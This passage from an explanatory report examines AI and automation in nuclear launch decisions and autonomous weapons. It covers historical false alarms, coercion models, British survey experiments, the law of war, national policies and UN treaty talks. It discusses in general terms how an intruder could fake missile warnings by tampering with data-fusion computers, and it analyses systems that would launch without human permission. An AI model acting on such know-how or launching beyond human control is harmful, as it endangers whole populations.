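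If an automatic system had handled those 147 possible threats, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly launching each time, it would have had about a 14 per cent chance of starting a war in 18 months.

NORAD fixed many of the faults. It built a separate $16 million testing centre so that simulated attacks would no longer run on the live system, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for Congress. But in GAO (1985), auditors testified that false events had not stopped. Most such fixes prevent a known failure from happening again, but the next alarm may have a different cause.

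Sixty years without an accidental nuclear launch are compatible with an annual risk as high as 5 per cent, by the rule of three. They also provide little evidence about automatic launch, because people were reviewing the warnings throughout.

### Too few attacks to learn from

An AI system would have the same sensors as the officers but might weigh the data better. However, Horowitz pointed out that its only training data on a large nuclear attack would come from simulations.

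Developers of an automatic launch system would have plenty of real data on harmless events. American satellites already compared the heat they detected with records of earlier Soviet launches, and 3,703 routine conferences in 18 months also provided many examples.

The 1979 false alarm illustrates a problem with training a model on simulated attacks. The alarm came from software written to resemble a Soviet strike, so a model trained on similar simulations might have classified it as a real attack with high confidence. The officers rejected it because their satellites and radars showed nothing. A model could make the same comparison, but only if it received the sensor data separately and its developers had trained it on cases in which the display and the sensors disagreed.

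Testing would be difficult for the same reason. Engineers could measure how often the model raised false alarms on ordinary days, but not how often it would recognise a real attack. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the false alarm rate is below 1 in 100,000 per day, they would need about 300,000 independent days without a false alarm, or more than 800 years. Replaying old data could shorten the test, but that data would not include future weapons, new software or an opponent who had studied the model.

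Even tests can cause alarms. During a simulation at a new American radar site in March 1980, the system classified one simulated target as real and NORAD called a conference, according to a document published by the National Security Archive. The site was not yet operational, so the mistake did no harm.

### Spoofing and intrusion

An attacker could create a shared fault deliberately. Fooling the sensors would be hard, because the attacker would have to imitate the heat of missile launches for the satellites and then produce matching objects for the radars at the right places and times. It might be easier to break into a computer that combines the data and insert a false attack there. The chip that failed in 1980 did something similar by accident, changing the warning messages while every satellite and radar worked normally.

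None of the four alarms involved an intruder. But Hays warns that switching to digital nuclear command equipment creates new vulnerabilities to cyberattack and electronic interference, so the 1980 record is a less reliable guide to future faults.

Some protections against accidents would not stop an intruder. After the 1980 alarms, NORAD added a number to each message, calculated from its contents, so the receiving computer could detect corruption. An intruder who could change the message could also recalculate the number. Signing the data at each sensor with a secret key would be much safer, but would not help if the intruder controlled the sensor. Separate lines from the satellites and radars to the people making the decision would force an intruder to break into several systems at once.

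An automatic launch system would give attackers a stronger reason to fake a warning, because they would have to deceive only software. A third country or a small group could then start a war between two nuclear powers. Under the present American arrangement, attackers would also have to convince officers and the president that the warning was real.

Intruders could also use false alarms to hide a real attack. Brown worried in 1980 that repeated false alarms might lead officers to ignore a real one, and Hart and Goldwater asked whether the crews could have handled an attack that began with a burst of erroneous data. An automatic system would have the same weakness if designers programmed it to distrust its sensors after several false alarms, because an enemy could produce those alarms shortly before attacking. Without that programming, the same false alarms could make it launch.

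## Whether an automatic threat would deter or coerce

A state might accept some risk of a false launch if an automatic system made its enemies less likely to attack. Lowther and McGiffin want such a system for the United States partly for this reason. The reasoning comes from a theory of threats that the American economist Thomas Schelling developed during the Cold War. The theory applies to any threat, so it also suggests that an invader could use an automatic system to stop other countries from helping its victim.

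### Why nuclear threats are hard to believe

A nuclear power may threaten to attack another for crossing some line. If the target crosses it anyway, the threatening state has little reason to attack, because the target would retaliate with its surviving weapons and destroy it. The target can work this out beforehand, so it may ignore the threat.

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes a long dispute over whether nuclear threats achieve anything beyond self-defence. Sceptics point to Pakistan's failure in the Kargil War of 1999, when it sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir and hoped that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the new situation.

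Schelling argued that a state can make a threat believable by giving up some control. The usual illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window, he can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Schelling also described a "threat that leaves something to chance", a tactic strategists call brinkmanship. Instead of promising to start a nuclear war, a state can take steps that make one more likely, such as putting its forces on high alert, and rely on the other side's fear of that shared risk.

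Leaders can also stake their reputation on a public threat or let junior officers launch nuclear weapons. With all these methods, a person still has to choose to launch. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that an automatic system could be more convincing because a computer does not factor in whether a launch is suicidal unless its programmers have designed it to.

### A model of when a target yields

A simple model shows how much an automatic system would have to change. Let *p* be the chance that resisting leads to a nuclear launch, *L* the target's loss if that happens, and *S* the target's stake, or what it would give up by yielding. The target yields if:

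*p* × *L* > *S*

Suppose the target would lose 100 if the threat were carried out and 5 if it yielded. These numbers are invented, and only their ratio matters. If the target thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that a human leader would carry out the threat, its expected loss from resisting is 2, so it resists. If an automatic system raises the chance to 15 per cent, the expected loss rises to 15 and the target yields. Any chance above 5 per cent would make it yield, so a threat can succeed even if a launch remains unlikely.

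In the formula, a target that yields is safe. But an automatic system might launch by accident even after the target obeys every demand, so the target should consider only the danger that resisting adds.

| Threat | Launch chance if target resists | Launch chance if target yields | Extra loss from resisting | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human decides | 2% | 0% | 2 | Resists |
| Automatic, few accidents | 15% | 3% | 12 | Yields |
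| Automatic, many accidents | 15% | 12% | 3 | Resists |

A system that often launches by accident is therefore a poor threat, because yielding to it buys little safety.

The threatening state also faces the accident risk. A 0.1 per cent daily chance of accidental launch adds up to about 3 per cent over 30 days. If this state would also lose 100 in a nuclear war and hopes to gain 5, the accident risk reduces its expected gain to about 2 if the target yields. If the target resists, the 15 per cent chance of launch gives it an expected loss of 15. The threat is therefore worth making only if the state is at least 88 per cent sure that the target will yield. After 51 days, the accident risk alone would cancel the gain. A state that hoped to gain 50 would need to be only about 24 per cent sure over the same 30 days.

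### What British parliamentarians and the public said

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the theory with three survey experiments in Britain. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to defend. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Both versions stated that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order.

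In the two studies of the public, the researchers randomly assigned each person one version. The parliamentarians were too few to divide, so each read both versions in random order. The table shows how answers about the automatic threat differed from those about the human-controlled one.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
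| Perceived chance of a launch if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (about 39% for both) |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | No significant difference | 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of a launch by mistake | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

The 12.3-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), and that p-value implies a 95 per cent confidence interval no wider than about 5 to 20 points. Schwartz and Horowitz later put the public's gap at over 13 points in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026). They describe a sample of more than 1,000 people, so the figure may come from the second study.

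The automatic threat had a weaker effect on what people wanted to do. In the first study, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing Putin's line when the threat was automatic, compared with 10.9 per cent when he would decide. But between 42 and 47 per cent still supported crossing it.

The first study's results also fit the yield model badly. Automation raised the perceived danger of crossing the line by about 12 points, but it also raised the perceived danger of a mistaken launch, even if NATO stayed back, by about 13. Automation therefore did not make yielding seem any safer relative to resisting, yet people became less willing to resist. They may have assumed that Russia would switch the system off once NATO gave in, or the idea of an automatic system may simply have frightened them. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident could encourage a target to back down, but that makes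 sense only if backing down ends the danger.

The parliamentarians' answers are harder to explain, because the automatic threat made them more willing to back down even though they didn't find it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz think the parliamentarians may have been less certain of their 39 per cent estimate when a computer was in charge, and wanted to avoid the worst outcome. Only the average chance matters in the model, so this explanation requires that people dislike the uncertainty itself. The researchers also suggest that a politician could more easily justify giving in to something unprecedented.

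The result may also be partly due to chance. Nine points is about ten of the 117 parliamentarians, and the p-value of about 0.02 implies a confidence interval of very roughly 1 to 17 points. The researchers also compared the two threats on three questions. Even if automation affected none of the answers, and the answers were independent, there would be about a 6 per cent chance of at least one result this strong. The finding justifies repeating the survey with more politicians but is not firm evidence that automatic threats work on them.

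### Backlash, and the limits of a survey

Schwartz and Horowitz expected an automatic threat to provoke a backlash, with the public seeing Russia as more threatening, wanting more military spending and opposing nuclear disarmament more strongly. They found no significant difference from a human-controlled threat on any of these measures. Threat perceptions were already high and support for disarmament already low after the human-controlled threat, which left little room for change. The comparison therefore shows only that automating a nuclear threat did not clearly add to any backlash, not that nuclear threats cause none. The researchers did not ask the parliamentarians these questions.

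A survey also leaves out much of what would decide a real crisis. Respondents read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on, which is probably what a real government would argue about most. They could not consult allies, make a counter-threat or offer Russia a way out, and their choices put no lives at risk. The scenario also assumed that the war in Ukraine had ended in 2025, which did not happen.

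The experiments are still useful because there is no historical case of a state using an automatic launch system to coerce another. They provide reasonable evidence that automation makes a nuclear threat more believable to the British public, but much weaker evidence that automation would change a government's decision.

### Convincing an enemy that the system is real

A system cannot deter an enemy that does not know about it. A secret system might still help its owner wait out a doubtful warning, as Perimeter was meant to do.

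If a state announces its system, the enemy may suspect a bluff, because a bluffer could gain the same concessions without the accident risk and most leaders are reluctant to give up control over nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that the enemy doesn't have to be certain. If, in the model, a real system would launch 15 per cent of the time and a bluffer's human leaders would launch 2 per cent of the time, then with a stake of 5 the enemy should yield when it thinks the chance that the system is real is above 23 per cent. With a stake of 10, the figure rises to 62 per cent. Partial belief may therefore be enough to win a minor concession, but probably not to make NATO abandon a member.

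The threatening state would struggle to prove that its threat was automatic. It probably wouldn't show the enemy its code, because the enemy might find a weakness. Even if the state shared the code, the enemy could not tell whether it was the version connected to the missiles, or whether a hidden command could stop it. A test could show that the software can fire a missile, but not that it would do so in a crisis without anyone's permission.

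A leader's claim to have made a threat automatic might be more plausible if he is losing a war, because he has more reason to gamble, or if he is an autocrat who distrusts his generals and may prefer a machine. Announcing the system publicly also puts his reputation at risk if someone exposes a bluff. But all of this could be true of a leader who is bluffing, so spies and intercepted messages would probably be the best evidence.

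Even a real system commits its owner less if he can switch it off. When NATO aircraft cross the line, he still has to choose whether to accept a nuclear war, but now he must act to prevent the launch, perhaps within minutes. If he would cancel nine launches out of ten, the chance of a launch is still 10 per cent, which in the example is enough to make the target yield. Removing the switch would strengthen the threat, but then nobody could stop a launch caused by a false alarm.

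The first public study told people that a computer would make the final decision, but the second left that sentence out because a real system might allow an override. People in the second study still found the automatic threat more believable, but their support for crossing the line no longer differed by a statistically significant amount. The estimate was imprecise and in the same direction as in the first study, so it does not show that the wording caused the change in results.

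### Deterring an attack and shielding an invasion

Few people doubt that a country under massive nuclear attack would want to retaliate, so a dead-hand system like Perimeter only has to ensure that the country can. A leader who threatens nuclear war to protect an invasion is able to launch but has strong reasons not to. To make that threat credible, an automatic system would have to launch even if he were unwilling.

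Automation strengthens a threat most when the threat is least believable. If submarines already make retaliation 90 per cent likely, raising that to 95 per cent changes nothing for an attacker who would be deterred by a 5 per cent chance. A country with secure submarines therefore has little to gain from automating its response to a first strike, while an invader whose nuclear threat nobody believes could gain a great deal. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* instead contrasts the United States, which it says does not need an automated nuclear chain of command, with Russia, which it says does.

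Human leaders can sometimes make an aggressive threat believable without automating it. Schwartz and Horowitz cite newspaper reporting that American intelligence agencies at one point put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50 per cent if Russia's lines in southern Ukraine collapsed. Automation would add less to a threat that an opponent already takes seriously.

The trigger for an aggressive threat is also more dangerous. Perimeter's trigger requires nuclear explosions on home territory, which are rare and hard to mistake. The system in the Estonian scenario would launch when it detected a NATO missile or strike aircraft, and in a war zone such detections would be frequent and often ambiguous. If NATO aircraft were already flying missions when Russia switched the system on, the system would have to launch at once or make an exception for them.

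A precise trigger also shows the target how to avoid it. NATO could send ground troops to Estonia without using missiles or strike aircraft. Russia could add troop movements to the list of triggers, but every addition would give the system more ways to launch by mistake.

### How threatened states could respond

Schwartz and Horowitz recommend that nuclear powers strengthen their ability to retaliate after a first strike. A state that is confident its forces would survive has less reason to automate them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* similarly concludes that nuclear powers with more confidence in their second strike seem less likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways. Strengthening retaliatory forces is the most promising response to defensive automation, provided that one side's new weapons do not make the other fear a first strike. It would do much less to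 reduce an invader's incentive to automate, because nobody believes he would use his weapons, however well they are protected.

States could also announce in advance that they would sanction any country that builds an automatic launch system. They might not detect a secret system, but a state has to reveal its system to coerce others with it. If claiming to have one were enough to trigger sanctions, they would also punish a state that was bluffing. Sanctions probably would not stop a government that had already accepted the consequences of an invasion.

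A treaty against automatic launch would apply whether the threat was meant to deter or to coerce. Compliance would be extremely hard to verify, for the same reason that a state would struggle to prove that its system was real. The treaty could still make an open threat more damaging to the state that made it, especially if members also wrote the ban into their own laws, as Schwartz and Horowitz suggest. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on human control of nuclear decisions in late 2024, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, but the agreement is informal and does not include Russia.

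Schwartz and Horowitz want NATO to rehearse its response in wargames, regardless of what governments agree to. The alliance would be harder to rush into conceding if it had already decided what evidence it would need and which forms of help for Estonia would not set off the automatic system. They advise NATO against building its own automatic system, which would add a second source of accidental launches.

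## The law of war, national policies and treaty talks

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The law of war, or international humanitarian law, applies to them as it does to any other weapon, but governments disagree about whether it is enough. Governments have made only brief promises to keep a human in control of nuclear launches.

### Three duties and one attack

Anyone who plans an attack must follow the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, contains the fullest written version of these rules. The United States and Turkey have not joined it, but the basic rules are also customary law, which binds every state.

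Suppose a commander wants to stop ammunition from reaching the front. Jamming rules out a remotely piloted drone, so he launches one that will search ten kilometres of road for half an hour and attack the first army lorry it recognises. One kilometre of the road runs through a village, and nobody can contact the drone after launch.

Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. An army lorry full of shells is a military objective, but a farmer's lorry of the same model is not, and one carrying wounded soldiers under a red cross has special protection. The drone's target profile is mostly the vehicle's shape, so the drone might attack any of the three.

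The attack could still be lawful, because the commander has to do everything feasible to verify the target but does not have to be certain. He has a good case if scouts watched the road all morning and saw only military traffic, and a poor one if one in five of these lorries belongs to a farmer, although no rule sets a maximum error rate. In a summary of an earlier round of the GGE's talks, the chair noted that the law places obligations on states and people, not machines, according to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work*. A court would therefore ask what the commander had reason to expect, not whether the drone understood the difference between the lorries.

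Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Suppose the village covers a tenth of the road, and a strike there would kill five civilians while a strike elsewhere on the road would kill none. If the drone is equally likely to find a lorry on any kilometre, the expected number of civilian deaths is 0.5. The commander might accept that to destroy a load of ammunition. But a pilot who found the lorry in the village would have to weigh the ammunition against five deaths, and might wait two minutes for the lorry to drive out. It is not settled whether the "attack" that the commander must judge is the whole mission or the single strike. In this case he can avoid the question by excluding the village from the search area, which leaves the drone nine-tenths of the road to search.

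The duty to take precautions includes choosing weapons and methods that reduce harm to civilians, and cancelling an attack once it becomes clear that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. A pilot can break off an attack when a bus pulls up behind the lorry, but nobody can call off a drone that has no communications link. The commander therefore has to take precautions before launch, for instance by shortening the search or choosing an hour when the road is quiet. If a piloted drone could have got through the jamming and done the job equally well, using the autonomous one might breach this duty.

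The strike in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 was a harder case for the attacker. A petrol station is normally civilian, but it can become a military objective if, for example, army vehicles fill up there. A propane tank looks the same whoever buys the gas, so image recognition could not have determined whether the station was a military objective. Before launch, a person had to judge how the enemy used the station and estimate how many people were likely to be near it.

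### Responsibility when nobody meant it

Suppose the drone destroys a farmer's lorry and kills him and his two children, even though the commander had posted scouts, the developers had tested the software and disclosed its error rate, and everyone had followed the procedure. War crimes generally require a guilty state of mind, and the International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge. None of these people intended to kill a civilian. A commander can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes by his subordinates, but software cannot commit a crime.

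The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that this gap makes such weapons unethical, because fighting justly requires that someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths. The campaign Stop Killer Robots similarly argued in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered at the GGE's March session, that meaningful responsibility requires meaningful human control.

Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that a state is responsible for unlawful acts by its armed forces whether or not it can convict an individual, and that the same gap exists when people decide to fire. Nobody aboard the USS Vincennes meant to shoot down an airliner, but the ship did, killing all 290 people on it. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the Iranian victims' families, without accepting legal liability. Some careless conduct is also punishable. If the commander knew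 that the software often confused farm lorries with army ones and launched the weapon anyway, some courts could treat his recklessness as a crime, and many countries could charge him under their own military law.

These replies narrow the gap considerably, but they leave honest mistakes, which criminal law often doesn't punish, whether a person or a machine fired. Autonomous weapons could make such mistakes more common, and they give commanders a reason not to learn too much about the software's faults. Both problems are easier to limit if somebody has to test the weapon, record its decisions and tell the commander what the tests showed. Without a record, investigators might never find out whether the scouts, the software or the commander was at fault.

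### Whether machines should kill people at all

The dignity objection is that it is wrong for a machine to decide that a person will die, even if the killing is lawful and accurate. In 2023 a speaker told the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, that an algorithm might determine what is legal but never what is ethical, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. In August 2026 the UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC called autonomous targeting of humans a "moral red line", Gulf News reported.

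People who reject the objection question whether a human decision makes any difference to the victim. An artillery shell cannot consider anyone's humanity either, and the gunner may never see the people it kills. They also argue that if software killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, insisting on a human decision would cause more civilian deaths. The objection's defenders can answer that the gunner's commander decided to fire on those people, or on the place where he thought they were, and could have decided otherwise.

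Part of the disagreement is about whether killing can be wrong because of how it happens as well as how many die. Improving the software would not resolve this question. The objection that automated killing violates human dignity applies mainly to weapons that target people. It is hard to see whose dignity suffers when a ship's gun shoots down a missile, and the objection is much weaker when the target is an empty lorry than when it is a man running across a field.

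Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has made the best-known case that machines could obey the law of war better than soldiers do. He argues that a robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a frightened soldier would shoot. In his view, it also feels no anger or wish for revenge, and it does not distort what it sees to fit what it expects. He proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each intended attack against the law and block any that would break it. He also suggested that robots could watch the soldiers beside them and report any crimes they commit.

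The air defence mistakes support part of Arkin's argument. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fired in self-defence, whereas an uncrewed battery could have waited without risking a crew. The sailor on the Vincennes who misreported what his screen showed made the kind of error Arkin has in mind.

But these advantages depend on designers choosing to use them. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy says Ukraine tested drones near Chasiv Yar that were supposed to kill everything they detected. An ethical governor also needs correct information about the target, and one that relied on the outdated database entry for the school at Minab would have allowed the missile strike. Arkin's claim is about what future machines could do. No public evidence shows that any autonomous weapon now in service distinguishes civilians from fighters better than soldiers do in the same conditions.

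### What American policy requires

Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons but requires the US military to design them so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon has deliberately left "appropriate" flexible. In a 2018 paper for the GGE, the United States explained that the right level depends on the weapon and the situation, and that human judgement does not require manual control of each shot. A commander who understands the lorry-hunting drone, sets its area and time limit, and decides to launch it could therefore meet the requirement.

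The 2023 version of the directive adds more specific requirements. Developers must test the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request further instructions. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field, although the deputy defence secretary can waive this review when there is an urgent military need. Because the directive is an internal order, a president or defence secretary can change it without Congress, and it gives the victims of a strike no right to sue.

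Several changes in 2026 pointed towards more autonomy. In January Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued a memo with a strategy to speed up the Pentagon's use of AI, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. The targeting doctrine of April included the possibility that the armed forces might need completely autonomous systems. The presidential memorandum of 5 June gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive, so some of the 2023 requirements may no longer apply.

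Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was over a rule stricter than the directive. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and it labelled the company a supply chain risk for refusing to drop its ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said this year that "Today, frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", according to Gulf News. That objection is about current reliability, so better models could remove it, but the dignity objection would remain.

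Both sides have reasonable concerns. A developer may know about faults in its model that a military buyer has not yet discovered, and an elected government has good reason not to let its suppliers decide how it fights. A supplier's terms are a limited safeguard because they cover only that company's models, and the Pentagon can buy from others. The drones that choose targets in Ukraine mostly run small image-recognition programs, which an agreement about a large language model would not affect.

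### France, Britain, Russia and China

France says that it bans lethal autonomous weapons but allows "partially autonomous" ones. A French admiral told AFP that a commander always exercises "appropriate control", which varies with the system and the situation. The scope of the ban therefore depends on where France draws the line between full and partial autonomy. France might well classify the lorry-hunting drone as partially autonomous, because a commander chose the kind of target, the road and the time.

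Britain's 2022 policy on defence AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. As with the American phrase, what this requires depends largely on how the adjective is interpreted. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Britain welcomed the GGE's report and asked for a mandate that could command broad support, according to the United Nations' unofficial machine transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. France was willing to go further, saying that the new mandate could be to negotiate, but that France would work with states that disagreed.

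Russia told the same meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It accepts that existing law applies and that human control is important, but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. It also claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war, as Arkin argues, but without the safeguards he proposes.

China's position is harder to classify. It supports continued work on rules, and in a 2022 working paper it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. The paper defines these as weapons that are lethal, act without human intervention throughout their mission, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and can learn and develop beyond what people expect. A weapon must have all five features, so almost any weapon with an off switch would fall outside the ban. In January 2026 the Chinese defence ministry called swarms of autonomous drones the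 "new face of warfare". The Stockholm research institute SIPRI reports that China, Israel, Russia and the United States all insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the GGE's description of the weapons, while most states wanted to drop it.

Though their language differs, it is doubtful that any of the five policies would stop its government from launching the drone in the example.

### What the experts agreed in September

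The GGE met for 30 days over three years before adopting its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Besides the characterisation in paragraph 25, the report affirms that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and prohibits those that cannot comply with it. It requires "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance and sets out measures to reduce risk and preserve accountability.

The text became weaker in the final week. The draft had listed what human control involves, according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September. A responsible chain of command would oversee the weapon, and users would limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. Only a human could change the weapon's targets or mission, and someone would be able to switch it off. Panama later regretted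 that the adopted report had lost practical guidance on applying human judgement and control. France said the missing elements included legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a weapon changing its own mission.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version no longer mentions ethical considerations or the design and development of weapons. It also omits the requirements that a weapon be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but Austria also complained that a few delegations had made last-minute changes.

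The loss of predictability may matter less than it seems. The Chair says the report still requires an understanding of how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances, and nobody can have that understanding of a wholly unpredictable weapon. The loss of traceability is more serious, because traceability would help investigators establish who was at fault after an unlawful strike.

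The report is not binding, and some states joined the consensus only after stating that it changed little. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said before the Group adopted the report that the word "must" in it reflects only a state's existing obligations. Turkey also said that "control and human judgment" is not a new legal standard and does not require constant direct control, and that the work should not lead to a binding treaty.

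### The vote in New York and the conference in Geneva

Support for negotiations has grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to begin, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). A year later the number was 76, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members.

In October 2026, 163 states voted in the First Committee for a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). In 2023, 164 states had supported the first resolution on the subject, which only stressed the urgent need to address the challenges these weapons raise. *Large majority against killer robots* (2023) reported that the United States voted for that resolution and China abstained. China was not among the states that voted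 against the 2026 resolution.

General Assembly resolutions on such matters are recommendations, so the vote did not oblige any country to negotiate. The CCW can produce a binding protocol, but it works by consensus, so any member can block one. Campaigners wanted the CCW's Review Conference, held from 16 to 20 November, to allow one year for negotiating a protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations.

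Russia's procedural objections forced several meetings to be cancelled that week, and the final session ran past four in the morning on Saturday 21 November, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on "develop".

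According to Anews, the GGE will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, and then recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" because a binding treaty remains possible. The new mandate is progress, since the previous one was only to formulate elements of an instrument. But the consensus rule will still apply in 2028, so the states that opposed a binding treaty this year will be able to block one then.

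Supporters could instead negotiate through the General Assembly or among themselves. States did this with the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines after the CCW had agreed only to weaker restrictions. South Africa, South Korea and India warned against splitting the talks this way. A treaty without the United States, Russia and Israel would not bind some of the states closest to using these weapons. It could still make the weapons harder to sell and embarrassing to use, though the stigma against mines has had limited effect. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared Russia.

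### What the ICRC would ban

The ICRC wants binding rules that go further than the GGE's text and prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. In its working paper for the August and September session, it also proposed limiting the targets of all other autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars.

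The ICRC argues that it is hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons that target people would not risk attacking civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. A soldier who drops his rifle and raises his hands still has the same body shape and heat. The ICRC also fears that armed groups and criminals would obtain these weapons, and that police would adopt them even though human rights law allows police to use force only when absolutely necessary.

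Restricting autonomous weapons to objectives that are military by nature guards against attacks on objects whose military use has ended. An army that uses a civilian bus to carry troops makes it a military objective for as long as that use lasts. If the bus returns to its normal route before an autonomous weapon finds it, the weapon will attack civilians. A tank's status doesn't change so quickly. The rule would have barred Russia from sending an autonomous drone against an ordinary petrol station, even one that served army vehicles. The commander in the example could still use autonomous weapons against purpose-built army lorries, but would need a piloted drone to attack civilian lorries carrying ammunition.

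These rules would put the forces that follow them at a real disadvantage, mostly where jamming prevents a person from choosing the target. They would also let autonomous weapons attack a tank with its crew inside, so they would not satisfy everyone who objects to machines killing people. But a soldier can apply them more easily than a rule against "excessive" harm.

Russia opposes a binding treaty mainly because it considers existing law sufficient. The United States also opposes one, but was less categorical in its September statement. It called for further work on how existing rules apply and when states should review modified weapons, and proposed that states voluntarily share their practices. The argument for existing law has some force, because an indiscriminate weapon is already illegal and a state that ignores the present rules may ignore new ones too. But the present rules leave much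 to each commander's judgement, and the ICRC argues that some autonomous attacks are risky enough to rule out in advance. Voluntary exchanges could help careful states learn from each other, but would do little to restrain careless ones.

Inspectors under any treaty would struggle to verify what a drone's software does. Limits on visible features would be somewhat easier to check than limits on code, but the same drone can often switch between piloted and autonomous flight. Investigators would find violations mainly as they did in Zaporizhzhia, where they recovered unencrypted software from wreckage.

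### The gap for decision-support systems

The talks do not cover software such as Lavender or Maven, because paragraph 25 describes only systems that can attack without human intervention. Jean-Marc Rickli, of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, told AFP that this agenda is "very narrow" and leaves out target generation, where the use of AI is growing. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, asked what kind of supervision would ensure that an operator does more than rubber-stamp the machine's recommendations.

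The three duties still apply to every strike that such software proposes. A commander who attacks a wrongly listed family home cannot defend himself just by saying that the computer suggested it. But the law does not specify how long an officer must study a proposed target, how accurate the list must be, or what record he must keep. An army could therefore fully comply with a future treaty on autonomous weapons while its officers approved thousands of targets, spending 20 seconds on each.

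Governments have started a separate discussion that could cover this software. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold informal exchanges in Geneva on military AI in general, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against. The exchanges have no mandate to write rules. Minimum standards for checking targets would be more practical than a ban, since armies already depend on the software and some of it may help them avoid mistakes.

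### Promises about nuclear launch

The longest-standing joint pledge on AI and nuclear weapons dates from 2022, when the United States, Britain and France promised to maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions to use nuclear weapons. General Cotton repeated much of this wording to the Senate in 2025 and applied it to decisions to stop using nuclear weapons as well as to start.

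On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first such joint statement by the leaders of the United States and China. It is much narrower than the 2022 pledge because it covers the decision but not the warnings and advice that inform it. It is also a political statement, and one of the two leaders has left office.

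According to Hays, Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 states a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including "the principle requiring positive human actions in execution" of a president's decision. Although the section is part of a statute, the word "should" makes this policy weaker than a prohibition, and a later Congress can repeal the section.

| Commitment | What it covers | Legal force | Can other states verify it? |
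|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French pledge, 2022 | Informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use | None, a political promise | No |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | None, a political promise | No |
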